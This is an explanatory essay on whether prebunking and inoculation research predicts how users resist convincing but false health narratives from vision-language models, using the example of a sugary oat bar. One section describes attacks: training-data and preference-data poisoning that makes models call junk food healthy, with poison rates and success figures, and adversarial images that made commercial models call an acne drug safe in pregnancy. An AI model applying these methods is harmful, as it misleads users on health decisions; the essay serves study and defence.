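# Do prebunking and inoculation studies of health misinformation predict how users resist a persuasive but false narrative from a vision-language model?

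## Inoculation, prebunking, illusory truth and models that read images

Psychological inoculation prepares people for a misleading argument before they encounter it. It warns them that someone may try to mislead them and shows them a weakened example of the argument with its refutation. Psychologists have tested the method for decades in trials, many on health misinformation and nearly all on claims, headlines and posts written by people. AI assistants now also write accounts of everyday products, and some of those accounts are well argued but false. The older trials were not designed to predict how readers would resist such accounts, but they are the largest body of evidence available for making that prediction.

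A false narrative is a coherent, reasoned and untrue account of what an image shows. For example, a shopper might photograph a packaged oat bar, whose first listed ingredients are sugar syrup and palm oil, and ask the assistant on her phone whether it is healthy. The assistant replies in four smooth sentences that the oats release their energy slowly, the fruit adds fibre and vitamins, and the portion is modest, so the bar is a sound choice for the afternoon. A dietitian might use any of those phrases about some other food, but together they give a false account of this one. A wrong one-word label, such as "salad", would be a much weaker error, since the shopper could refute it by looking at the bar.

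Questions like hers are common. In a Pew Research Center survey covered by Good Morning America, 20% of adult chatbot users sought diet and fitness information from chatbots. In Pew's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a June 2026 survey, 34% of US adults reported using chatbots for at least one of eight health and medical reasons.

### How the assistant arrives at a false yes

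The assistant runs on a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides this work into encoding, reasoning and decoding. A visual encoder cuts the photograph into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers. A component that *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls the "projector" converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer one word or part of a word at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the picture, the question and the text so far. This produces fluent prose whether or not the content is right.

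A model can wrongly approve a food without anyone intending to mislead the user. In *OmniFood-Bench*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed six models photographs of food, including packaged food, and asked whether a person with a given condition should eat it. In one case GPT-5.1 correctly identified a plate of sweet and sour pork and its ingredients, but estimated the carbohydrate at about 30 grams when it was over 80. Most of the difference was sugar in the clear glaze. It then judged the dish acceptable in moderation for a diabetic. Those models are now out of date, and current ones are good at finding products by their labels. In *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), three commercially hosted models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, matched a named product to its place on a photographed shelf in 93% to 94% of front views. But finding a product on a shelf is a different task from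 judging whether someone should eat it, so this result gives little assurance about the advice.

Someone can also cause the false answer deliberately, through data poisoning (slipping altered examples into a model's training data so that it later answers ordinary questions falsely) or an adversarial image (one changed so slightly that people still see the original but the model misinterprets it). The shopper reads the same four sentences whatever the cause, so a forecast of her resistance has to start from the text and what she believes about its author.

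### Warning and refutation in advance

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), describes inoculation as having two parts. The first is a forewarning that an attack on a belief may be coming. The second is a refutation, given before the attack, that briefly states the falsehood and explains why it is wrong. The term comes from vaccination, which exposes the body to a weakened pathogen so that it forms antibodies. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* sets out the theory that a weakened argument similarly prompts people to form "mental antibodies". The forewarning gives people a motive to resist, which researchers in this field call threat, and the refutation gives them counterarguments.

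Prebunking is any correction or training that people receive before they encounter a falsehood, and inoculation is its best-studied form. The argument for acting early is that a falsehood can stay in memory and keep influencing people's judgement after they have read that it is untrue. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* explains that prebunking aims to neutralise the falsehood before people store it in memory.

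Researchers don't always follow these definitions. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* points out that some also apply the word "prebunking" to warnings and labels that fall short of inoculation. The "weakened dose" can mean the diluted argument alone or, as in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, the forewarning and the refutation together. Readers therefore need to know what a prebunking trial's participants saw before using a number from it. A line under the chat window saying that the assistant can make mistakes is at most a forewarning, because it refutes nothing, so a trial of full inoculation is poor evidence of the line's effect.

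Inoculations also differ in what they refute. Fact-based inoculation, which van der Linden and colleagues call issue-based, refutes one particular false claim. For the oat bar, it might read, "You may hear that this bar is healthy because it contains oats and fruit. It contains more sugar than either." Technique-based inoculation teaches people to recognise a misleading technique used in many claims. The shopper might learn about cherry-picking from an example in which an advertiser praises the calcium in a milkshake and leaves out the sugar. She would then have to notice by herself that the assistant has done the same with oats.

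The choice between fact-based and technique-based inoculation matters more than usual when a model writes the message. Fact-based inoculation requires someone to know the falsehood beforehand, which is hard when an assistant writes a new answer for each photograph. Technique-based inoculation does not require this, but it can help only if the false answer uses a technique that the training covered.

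Inoculation can also be passive or active. In passive inoculation, people read or watch a ready-made refutation, usually a short text or video. In active inoculation, they produce their own counterarguments, often in a game or quiz. A shopper in a hurry is more likely to have watched a video than finished a game, and people who choose to play a game may differ from her in other ways.

### Repetition and the sense of truth

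The illusory truth effect is the tendency to rate a claim as truer because one has seen or heard it before. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, describe the usual experiment. Participants first see a set of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate the truth of a mix of repeated and new statements. The effect is the average rating of the repeated statements minus that of the new ones. In the first round, participants may read the statements, rate how interesting they are, or sort them by topic. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, note that the gap before the second round can last from a few minutes to several weeks.

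The leading explanation is processing fluency. A statement feels easier to take in the second time, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth. A newer account, the referential theory, holds that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement, and that people judge well-connected ideas to be true. The two accounts are compatible, but the referential theory adds the condition that the repeated statement must keep its meaning, though not necessarily its wording. On that view, when the assistant tells the shopper that the oats are good for her, it is repeating a claim she has already seen in the words "wholesome oats" on the wrapper.

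Relying on repetition as a sign of truth is often sensible because, as Zajdler and Schnuerch observe, people generally come across a true statement more often than any one of its many false alternatives. The habit fails when something other than truth determines what gets repeated, as in advertising or a social media feed. It also creates a problem for fact-based inoculation, which must state a claim to refute it in advance and so may be a person's first exposure to that claim.

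The standard illusory truth experiment varies how often people have encountered a statement but not how well it is written. It therefore gives no direct support for the idea that smooth prose makes an assistant's answer more credible on first reading, as repetition does by making a statement easier to process.

### Four kinds of carry-over

A trial's external validity depends on whether the causal relationship it found still holds when the persons, settings, treatments or outcomes change, according to the definition by Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) quoted in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016). *Transporting* distinguishes between generalising a result from a sample to the population that supplied it and transporting a result to a population that is partly or wholly different. Predicting the shopper's response is closer to transport, but harder because the message and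 its author have changed as well as the circumstances.

Persuasion research has its own list of things that can change: source, message, channel, audience and setting. *Disseminating research findings* attributes these five variables to William McGuire, the psychologist whose experiments founded inoculation theory, who developed them from Harold Lasswell's description of communication as "who says what in which channel to whom with what effect". Together with the methodologists' definition, the list suggests four kinds of carry-over for a forecaster to check.

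The effect must carry over to a different source, message and setting. Participants in a typical trial read a single short claim in a post or headline from a stranger or a news outlet. The shopper reads several sentences of argument about an object in front of her, from an assistant she chose to consult. Trial participants also work through items that a researcher selected, often under instructions to judge their accuracy, whereas the shopper is standing in an aisle with her own question and can ask a follow-up.

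The last issue is which outcome a trial measures. Van der Linden and colleagues insist on separating beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A trial that measured how reliable people found a set of headlines did not measure how far the shopper's opinion of the bar moved or whether she bought it, which are the outcomes that matter most in the shop. Campbell and Stanley raised this issue in 1963, in a passage that *External Validity* (2015) quotes, when they asked to which "measurement variables" an effect would generalise, as well as to which populations and settings.

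McGuire's channel factor fits under setting. His audience factor needs less attention than the rest, since the adults in online trials also buy snacks and use chatbots. But their existing beliefs about the product can change how an inoculation works, so those are worth checking separately.

A difference between the trials and a shopper's situation matters to a forecast only if it changes the size of the effect. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* argues that most worries about external validity come down to effects that vary from case to case. Anyone who objects to a forecast because the trials used headlines and the shopper reads a paragraph therefore has to give a reason why inoculation should protect less, or more, against paragraphs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single study's result as information about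 one specific configuration of people, task and system, so a forecaster who wants to apply the result more widely also needs evidence that the differences do not matter.

### Reading an effect size

Inoculation trials measure belief on different scales, one from 1 to 7 and another from 0 to 100. To pool their results, reviewers divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. The result is called Cohen's d. *Patient-reported outcomes in meta-analyses* describes the same procedure for medical questionnaires. Hedges' g, which *Effect Estimates, Effect Sizes, Confidence Intervals, and P-values* lists beside Cohen's d, is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

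Suppose two groups of shoppers, one inoculated and one not, rate the statement "this bar is healthy" from 0 to 100 before and after they read the assistant's answer. The belief shift is the change in a person's rating. It averages 20 points without inoculation and 15 with it, and individual shifts have a standard deviation of 25. Inoculation therefore reduces the average shift by 5 points, which is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (5/25) or a 25% reduction in belief shift (5/20). Two more invented trials show how easily these two measures can diverge.

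| Invented trial | Belief shift without inoculation | Belief shift with inoculation | Standard deviation | Effect size (d) | Reduction in belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 points | 15 points | 25 points | 0.2 | 25% |
| B | 10 points | 5 points | 25 points | 0.2 | 50% |
| C | 20 points | 15 points | 10 points | 0.5 | 25% |

Trials A and B have the same effect size, but inoculation removed twice as large a share of the belief shift in B, where the false message was less persuasive. The percentage reduction equals d times the standard deviation, divided by the belief shift without inoculation. An effect size of d = 0.2 in a review therefore doesn't mean that inoculated users will be misled 20% less, and a forecaster needs the other two numbers to calculate the percentage. The percentage also becomes useless when the false message hardly changes anyone's beliefs, because the divisor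 is then close to zero.

Comparing values of d also requires checking which standard deviation each trial used. Some trials use the standard deviation of people's final ratings, and others use that of their belief shifts, which is often smaller. If ratings before and after each have a standard deviation of 25 and correlate at 0.8, the shifts have a standard deviation of about 16, and the same 5-point effect gives d = 0.32 instead of 0.2.

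Researchers commonly call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, following the statistician Jacob Cohen. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* describes these thresholds as arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with others in the same literature. It also mentions a more intuitive way to express an effect, as the probability that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from the other. With d = 0.2 and bell-shaped distributions, the shopper without inoculation would show the larger belief shift in about 56% of such pairs, compared with 50% if inoculation did nothing.

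### The order of the steps

A forecaster first chooses the outcome to predict, then takes an effect size from the trials on health misinformation and works out how much of it reflects better judgement and how much reflects general distrust. Next, the forecaster checks whether the user has a belief to protect, how often the user has already encountered the claim, what the user believes about the source, and whether the message shows the signs that the inoculation taught people to spot. Throughout, the forecaster corrects the estimate using results from trials that used AI systems. Finally, the forecaster turns the corrected figure into a forecast and designs the trial that could prove it wrong.

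## Saying exactly what is to be predicted

A prediction that users will "resist" a false narrative has no definite meaning until the forecaster specifies the exposure (what the person reads and how it reached her), the user and the outcome. For example, two forecasters could disagree about whether inoculated shoppers will resist the assistant's account of the oat bar, and both could be right if one means that the shoppers' opinion of the bar will hardly change and the other means that many of them will buy it anyway. Security researchers have described the exposure in detail, but they have measured very little about the people exposed.

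### False answers from poisoned training data

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, were the first to show that data poisoning can make a vision-language model answer ordinary questions with false narratives. They tested two kinds of attack. In a label attack, the model misidentifies what it sees, for instance taking Donald Trump for Joe Biden or a check-engine light for a low-fuel light. In a persuasion attack, it gives a false narrative. One persuasion attack aimed to make the model describe hamburgers and fries as healthy, and another to make it describe video gaming as good for children's physical health.

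The attacker slips pairs of pictures and captions into the data that a developer uses to fine-tune the model. Each pair looks correct to a person who inspects it, such as a photograph of a nutritious meal with a caption praising its vitamins. But tiny changes to the picture make the model process it as junk food, so the model learns to associate the praise with junk food. The attack requires no unusual input from the user, who takes an ordinary photograph and asks a question about it.

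Xu and colleagues worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on 3,500 image descriptions plus between 5 and 200 poisoned examples, then questioned it about 200 new photographs for each task. They report that as few as 50 poisoned examples, or 1.4% of the training set, were enough to achieve the attacker's aim. With that many, the label attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on the Trump task and more than 80% on the engine light task. The model's scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer might not find the problem in routine tests.

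In the video-game task, a model that Xu and colleagues had trained only on clean data already described gaming as good for physical health on about half the test images. A model that gives this false answer half the time is unreliable on the subject, though they call the result a neutral starting position. An attack that reached 90% on this task would have added only about 40 percentage points. Users could also meet the same false narrative without an attacker, as they could with the diabetic's sweet and sour pork.

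Some of the false narratives were easy to catch by looking at the picture. Asked about a burger and fries, one poisoned model answered that the meal was healthy because it contained fresh vegetables, including broccoli, and a protein-rich meat, but the picture showed no broccoli. The shopper can't see the oat bar's sugar syrup and palm oil, so she has no such clue unless she turns over the wrapper and reads the ingredients. A trial that used the burger answer would probably overestimate how well people resist the oat-bar answer.

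Later research has mostly extended the range of attacks. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) separates Shadowcast from backdoor attacks, in which the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. *CBV* (2026) describes a backdoor whose poisoned training pictures look natural. Backdoors matter less to the shopper because a photograph she takes herself would not normally contain the trigger. They are also easier to defend against. A defence in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) cut the success rate of three backdoors to below 3% wherever they had worked, and none of them took hold when only 0.1% of the training examples were poisoned. The defence relies on how a trigger draws the model's attention, so there is little reason to expect it to work against an attack like Shadowcast, which has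 no trigger.

Developers often finish a model by showing it pairs of answers and training it to favour the better one. Jian and Yang (October 2026) extended the threat to this stage of training in *DPOison-VL*. They altered only the pictures in some of the pairs and left every question, answer and preference correct. They repeated Shadowcast's junk-food task on three newer open models.

| Model | Junk food called healthy, 2% of pairs poisoned | Junk food called healthy, 5% of pairs poisoned |
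|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.0% | 98.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.5% | 73.5% |

The clean training set had 12,283 pairs, so 2% is roughly 250 pairs. An attack modelled on Shadowcast's technique had success rates of only 1.8% to 12.5% on three labelling tasks at this stage. The attacker in this study also needed a copy of the model before its final training, which is realistic for open models but not for the commercial assistant on the shopper's phone.

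### Altered pictures and commercial assistants

An attacker can fool a commercial assistant with an adversarial image without any access to the assistant's training. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered photographs using publicly available image encoders and showed them to six production models. Each model accurately reported what it perceived, so the attacker's falsehood reached the user backed by the assistant's reputation, which Zhang and colleagues call "AI authority laundering".

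Their most alarming case involves Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause major birth defects. They altered a photograph of the box so that models would take it for a prenatal supplement, then asked whether the product was safe in pregnancy. Five of the six models (Grok 4.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.6 Plus and GPT-5.4) said it was safe all five times they were asked. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and warned against it. In the reverse attack, Grok 4.2 mistook a box of the painkiller Tylenol, which doctors generally consider safe in pregnancy, for Roaccutane and warned that it could severely harm the baby.

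The product recommendations are closer to the shopper's situation. Every model preferred a $440 Casio watch to a $50 one, but chose the $50 one after Zhang and colleagues altered its photograph to resemble a Rolex. The researchers also replaced one product's picture on a page of smartwatches with an altered picture of a candy watch. ChatGPT Atlas, an assistant built into a web browser, viewed the page and recommended the candy watch as "more premium" than the others.

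These are single cases, and larger tests gave more varied results. Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-known historical events and asked each model five times whether the picture was authentic. Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 37.5% of runs, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 47.5%, GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick in 67.5%, and Grok 4.2 in 97.5%. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview did so every time, although its relative Gemini 3.1 Pro had resisted the acne-drug picture. In a test with 90 altered photographs of celebrities, four models named the person the attacker had chosen in 22% to 54% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was again the hardest to fool. Resistance therefore depends on the picture and the exact model, so a forecaster shouldn't treat one success or failure as typical. The models date from April 2025 to April 2026, and newer versions have since replaced several of them.

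Three details of the attack affect what a user would experience. The attacker has to control the picture, so the attack can reach a shopper who asks about a picture in an online shop or a social media post, but not one who photographs the bar herself. Text on the object makes the attack harder, because current models read text well. The drug boxes needed a much stronger alteration than ordinary photographs did, and a snack wrapper is also covered in text. A long answer can reveal the attack. Grok's full reply about Tylenol later mentioned Roaccutane by name, which an attentive user might have noticed. When the prompt asked for a single sentence, the reply left out Roaccutane but kept the false warning.

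"A false narrative from a vision-language model" therefore covers several different exposures. The shopper might get a false yes because the model was poisoned, the picture was altered, the model made an ordinary mistake or a seller paid for the recommendation. In each case, a forecaster needs to know the words she reads, what she can see of the product and whether the two conflict.

### What counted as success

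The rates above describe what models wrote. To score the junk-food attack, Xu and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, whether each exchange mentioned that the food was healthy. They counted each yes as a successful persuasion attack, regardless of whether the answer would persuade a reader.

They did recruit people, but to assess the models' answers. Eleven participants completed 18 questionnaires, each covering 30 answers from a clean or a poisoned model. The participants judged whether each answer matched the attacker's intended message, and rated from 1 to 5 how coherent it was, without looking at the picture, and how well it fitted the picture. Their yes-or-no judgements agreed with GPT-3.5-turbo's 99% of the time, which is good evidence that the automatic counts were correct. The poisoned models' answers remained coherent, although their fit to the picture declined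 slightly on the junk-food task.

Participants were not asked whether they believed the answers. The instructions told them to disregard factual correctness when rating coherence and relevance. Even if they had reported their beliefs, they would have been unusually well-warned readers, because the questionnaire's introduction explained that the study concerned data poisoning. A worked example in the instructions recommends a coherence score of 5 for a detailed false answer, because "the reasoning is convincing", and 3 for a correct one-line answer that hamburgers are not healthy, because it gives no explanation.

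Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the poisoned answers subtly mislead users. Their ratings support only the narrower claim that the answers read well and mostly fit the picture. This helps a forecaster because an incoherent answer would be easy to resist, but it doesn't show how many coherent answers people accept.

Zhang and colleagues aim closer to the question. They set out to ask what an attacker can make a human user believe, and they criticise earlier work for not asking it. But their study has no human participants. They count a false-narrative attack as successful if the model's response serves the attacker's purpose and the exchange looks normal to an observer. In the test with historical photographs, GPT-4o-mini classified each response by whether it called the event fake. They assume that some users change their beliefs in line with a model's responses. This is plausible,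 but a forecaster needs to know how many users do so and by how much.

Jian and Yang did not measure belief either. They used a language model as the main judge and themselves checked a set of answers from the labelling tasks. Leaving out belief is normal for the field. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists six standard measures of a poisoning attack: its success rate, the model's performance on clean data, the amount of poison needed, how long the effect persists, whether the poisoned examples carry correct labels, and how well the attack avoids detection. All six concern the model or its data. Researchers can assess whether a model is secure without asking what readers believe, so the omission is reasonable for their purposes.

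The closest thing to a measure of belief comes from research on unintended model errors. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) showed participants a question about a picture, a model's answer and its explanation, and asked whether the answer was correct. Participants, like blind users, could not see the picture. In one example, the model's answer was that a photograph showed noon, and its explanation mentioned the shadows and a clock on a building, but the correct answer was afternoon. When participants also saw a score for the explanation's quality, the rate at which they accepted incorrect answers fell by 15.4 percentage points, and their overall accuracy rose by 11.1 points.

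So people accept false explanations from these models, and information shown alongside an answer can make them more careful. The result does not transfer directly to the shopper. She can see the bar but not what it is made of, and she would have been inoculated beforehand instead of seeing a score beside each answer. The participants also judged whether a model was right rather than reporting how far their own opinion had moved.

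### From a false answer to a false belief

Attack success is one link in a longer chain. The share of users whom an attack misleads is a product of three quantities:

share misled = (share who ask a compromised model) × (share of those who get the false narrative) × (share of those readers who come to believe it because of the narrative)

An attack success rate measures how often a model gives the false narrative, which is a step between users asking a question and believing the answer. Suppose 1,000 people ask a poisoned model about junk food and it answers falsely 87% of the time, as Qwen3-VL-8B did at the lower dose. If 20% of the 870 people who read the false narrative come to believe it, the attack misleads 174 people. A stronger attack with a 97% success rate would mislead 194. An inoculation that lowered belief from 20% to 15% of readers would reduce the 174 to about 130. The 20% and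 15% are invented because none of the attack studies measured these rates.

Inoculation affects only the last quantity, so a forecast of how well people resist a narrative they have read doesn't need the attack success rate. That rate matters for estimating total harm, which also requires knowing how many people use the compromised model. The phrase "because of the narrative" is needed because some shoppers already think that oat bars are healthy, and counting them as persuaded would exaggerate the effect.

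Research on persuasion gives some support for using ratings of a message's quality as a guide to its effect. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude, after correcting for measurement error. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion and deception by language models, describes the relationship as relatively weak and notes that several studies measured only perceived persuasiveness. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) also cautions that readers can rate a message as very persuasive without changing their own position.

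Squaring 0.41 gives 0.17, so perceived effectiveness accounts for about a sixth of the variation in attitudes. The correlation is also hard to use for comparing messages, because people who already agree with a message tend to rate it as effective. This produces a correlation across people even if the highest-rated message changes no more minds than the others. Shadowcast's raters scored coherence instead of perceived effectiveness, and coherence is even less directly related to belief.

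Studies that did measure opinions before and after reading show that fluent text can have only a small effect. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* describes an experiment in which AI-written messages on issues such as a smoking ban changed opinions by only 2% to 4%, about as much as messages written by people. Most readers probably already had views on such issues. If the shopper has no opinion of an unfamiliar oat bar, the assistant's answer could influence her much more.

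### Choosing the user and the outcome

The cases in these studies involve very different users. A pregnant woman asking about a drug has strong reasons to consult a pharmacist. A shopper choosing between two watches has a product in her hand, a minor decision to make and little time, and may be content with the first plausible answer. In some of the social media examples, the person asking the assistant already has some doubt about the stranger's post they are checking. A forecast for "users" in general would average over all these people, and could change with the mix of users. It is safer to name one group and state what its members know about the product before they ask.

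A forecaster also needs to choose an outcome, because researchers use "persuasion" for many different measurements. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies of attitude change, intentions, compliance, support for policies, agreement and perceived effectiveness. For each study it used the outcome closest to an actual change in belief or behaviour, and it cautions that perceived effectiveness may overstate persuasion. For the oat bar, a forecaster has four main outcomes to choose from.

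| Outcome | Measurement for the oat bar | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift | Rating of "this bar is healthy" before and after the answer | Distrust of everything the assistant writes also reduces it |
| Discernment | Ratings of both true and false answers about several snacks | It does not show how far opinion of this bar moved |
| Purchase or consumption | Whether the shopper buys or eats the bar | Price, hunger and taste affect it too |
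| Checking another source | Whether she reads the ingredients or looks elsewhere | The other source may be wrong, or she may not understand it |

The same person can resist on one of these outcomes and not on another. The shopper might accept the assistant's account but leave the bar on the shelf because it is too expensive, or reject the account but buy the bar because she is hungry. She might also be half convinced, then turn the wrapper over, see sugar syrup at the top of the ingredient list and change her mind. Whether a rating recorded her as misled or resistant would then depend on whether it was taken before or after she turned the wrapper over.

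Purchase and consumption matter most for the shopper's health, but predicting them would also require predicting the price and her appetite. Checking matters because it can correct errors that no inoculation anticipated, but it reveals little about a shopper who rejects the answer without looking further. Only discernment, of the four outcomes, reveals blanket distrust, because measuring it requires true answers as well as false ones. A shopper who dismisses everything the assistant writes would show a small belief shift after the false answer, but she would also ignore a correct warning about an allergen.

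Belief shift is the best main outcome for this forecast. It measures the narrative's direct effect, price and appetite affect it less than they affect a purchase, and a forecaster can convert it to and from the effect sizes in the older trials. It cannot distinguish good judgement from distrust, so a second forecast should cover discernment.

### A prediction for the oat bar

With the exposure, the user and the outcome fixed, the forecast might read as follows.

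The participants are US adults who have asked a chatbot about food in the past month and have never eaten this oat bar. One day before the test, a random half watch a two-minute video that teaches people to recognise cherry-picking. The other half watch an unrelated video of the same length. In the test, everyone sees a photograph of the front of the wrapper and rates the statement "this bar is a healthy everyday snack" from 0 to 100. They then ask a general-purpose assistant whether the bar is healthy, read its four-sentence false answer and immediately rate the statement again. The average rating will rise 5 points less in the group that watched the cherry-picking video, with an 80% chance that the difference lies between 0 and 10 points.

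The 5 points come from the invented example of two groups of shoppers, and the range around them is also provisional. Evidence from real trials has to replace both. The rest of the wording determines which evidence is relevant. If the photograph showed the ingredients list, participants could refute the answer themselves, and the false narrative would probably move both groups less. If a month passed between the video and the test, some participants would have forgotten the lesson. If the assistant's answer invented a health benefit instead of selecting true-sounding facts, the video would have taught participants to look for the wrong thing.

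A difference of 12 points would count against the prediction, as would the inoculated group moving further towards the false answer than the other group, because both results fall outside the range. The forecaster expects to miss an 80% range one time in five, so one miss would not discredit them, but several misses in the same direction would show that the method for adjusting the older trials is biased.

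## Taking an effect size from trials on health misinformation

The oat-bar forecast predicts that inoculation will reduce the average belief shift by 5 points, but no evidence supports that figure yet. Published averages that could replace it range from about 0.14 to 0.43 standard deviations. They differ because reviewers pooled different trials, chose different outcomes and adjusted differently for unpublished studies. Most of these averages also describe people whom a researcher asked to rate a list of posts right after the inoculation.

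### What participants read, watch or play

In the simplest form of inoculation, participants read the forewarning and the refutation, sometimes in an infographic. Most health trials have used this form. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 15 health studies, 13 of which used graphics. The studies appeared between 2021 and 2023, and the pandemic prompted many of them, so they provide more evidence about COVID-19 than about other health topics, such as snack foods.

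In a video trial, participants watch someone explain a manipulation technique with an example. One widely used video on emotional language lasts about a minute and a half, and social media campaigns have run videos of 19 and 30 seconds. Games take longer and require participants to make choices. In *Bad News*, the player plays a producer of misinformation and learns six manipulation techniques by using them.

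After the text, video or game, participants in most trials see a series of posts or headlines, some misleading and some not. They rate how credible or manipulative each one is, or how willing they would be to share it. A control group rates the same items without the inoculation.

### A vaccine game in three trials

*Bad Vaxx* is a 15-minute online game about vaccine misinformation. It teaches players to recognise emotional storytelling, fake expertise, conspiracy theories and the naturalistic fallacy (the assumption that natural things must be good). The last of these is the closest to a claim a shopper might read about wholesome oats.

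In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*, Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested the game in three randomised trials with 2,326 US adults recruited through the survey site Prolific. The first trial had 690 participants in November 2020, and the second had 557 in January 2021. The third, in October 2021, had 1,079 participants who were representative of the US population.

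Each trial had three groups. One played a "good" version of the game, in which the player tries to defeat four characters who spread misinformation. Another played an "evil" version, in which the player becomes the characters' apprentice and helps them. The control group received no inoculation. Everyone then rated social media posts about vaccines, some of which used the four techniques. Pooling the three trials gave these effects, compared with the control group:

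| Outcome | "Good" version (d) | "Evil" version (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating misinformation as manipulative | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Telling manipulative posts from others | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Confidence in ratings of misinformation | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Willingness to share misinformation | −0.13 | Not significant |
| Willingness to share other posts | 0.21 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Gap between willingness to share other posts and misinformation | 0.34 | 0.11 |

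The "good" version's effects on the main outcome were consistent across the three trials, at 0.35, 0.31 and 0.32, while the "evil" version's ranged from 0.16 to 0.38. The effects look modest in the original units. In the third trial, the control group gave misinformation an average manipulativeness rating of 5.35, and players of the "good" version gave it 5.71. The control group already rated misinformation 2.14 points above other posts, and the "good" version widened that gap by about a quarter, to 2.64 points.

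The effect on sharing came mostly from players becoming more willing to share sound posts. Few people wanted to share the misinformation to begin with, so there was little room for a reduction. Appel and colleagues suggest that the rating task may have produced the rise, since participants could only show what they had learned by raising their scores for the sound posts.

The third trial also tested what players had learned. Participants judged 16 headlines that varied in whether they were true, whether they were manipulative and which technique they used, if any. Players identified the technique correctly 53% of the time, compared with 47% in the control group (d = 0.37). They did not become significantly better at judging whether headlines were true, although Appel and colleagues caution that the trial may have been too small to detect this. The distinction matters for the oat bar because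 a shopper can notice that the argument for "This bar is a healthy everyday snack" is slanted and still believe the claim.

The researchers registered their plans in advance and included all three trials in the average, so no disappointing result is missing from it. Most pooled estimates lack this strength. However, the participants had agreed to spend 15 minutes on a game, and they rated the posts as soon as it ended. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* reports that a second game also improved players' recognition of misinformation in two studies, one of them a randomised trial.

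### The pooled estimates

The oldest review, *A meta-analysis of research on inoculation theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010), found the highest average effect. Inoculated people were about 0.43 standard deviations more resistant to a persuasive message than people who received no treatment. Experiments in that tradition usually end with a full argument on one issue, which is closer to the assistant's four sentences than a list of headlines is. But they also usually inoculate people on that same issue, whereas the shopper's video teaches a general technique with a different product as its example.

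Lu and colleagues pooled 42 newer studies with 42,530 participants, all on misinformation. Inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.50). In the nine health studies that measured credibility, the reduction was smaller, at 0.28 (0.15 to 0.41). Inoculation improved credibility discernment by 0.20 across all topics but by only 0.06 on health, an estimate that comes from two studies and is not statistically significant.

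Lu and colleagues estimate that true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.37, slightly more than the average effect of 0.36. If those effects follow a bell curve, about one study in six has a true effect of zero or in the wrong direction. Leaving out one particular study lowers the average to 0.27.

The average effect also varied with trial design. It was 0.21 in studies that measured credibility only after the inoculation and 0.53 in those that measured it before and after. The oat-bar test takes ratings before and after, so the larger figure matches its design more closely, but that figure comes from only 12 studies and its interval runs from 0.22 to 0.85. Lu and colleagues suggest that participants may have benefited from practice on the same questions. Some of the difference could also come from dividing by the standard deviation of people's shifts instead of their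 final ratings.

Small trials produce erratic results, and if journals mostly publish the impressive ones, the published average will be too high. Reviewers check for this publication bias by plotting each study's effect against its precision. Without it, small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, but here they did not. To restore the balance, Lu and colleagues used trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical studies. It added 14 to the original 31, and the average effect fell from 0.36 to 0.14.

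The adjusted figure is uncertain too. Lu and colleagues report a 95% interval that just excludes zero, but their p-value of 0.07 implies an interval that includes it, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. Trim-and-fill can also overcorrect, because small studies sometimes have larger effects that are real, for example from a longer inoculation or closer supervision. Lu and colleagues also got 0.14 from a separate regression method, but it uses the same data.

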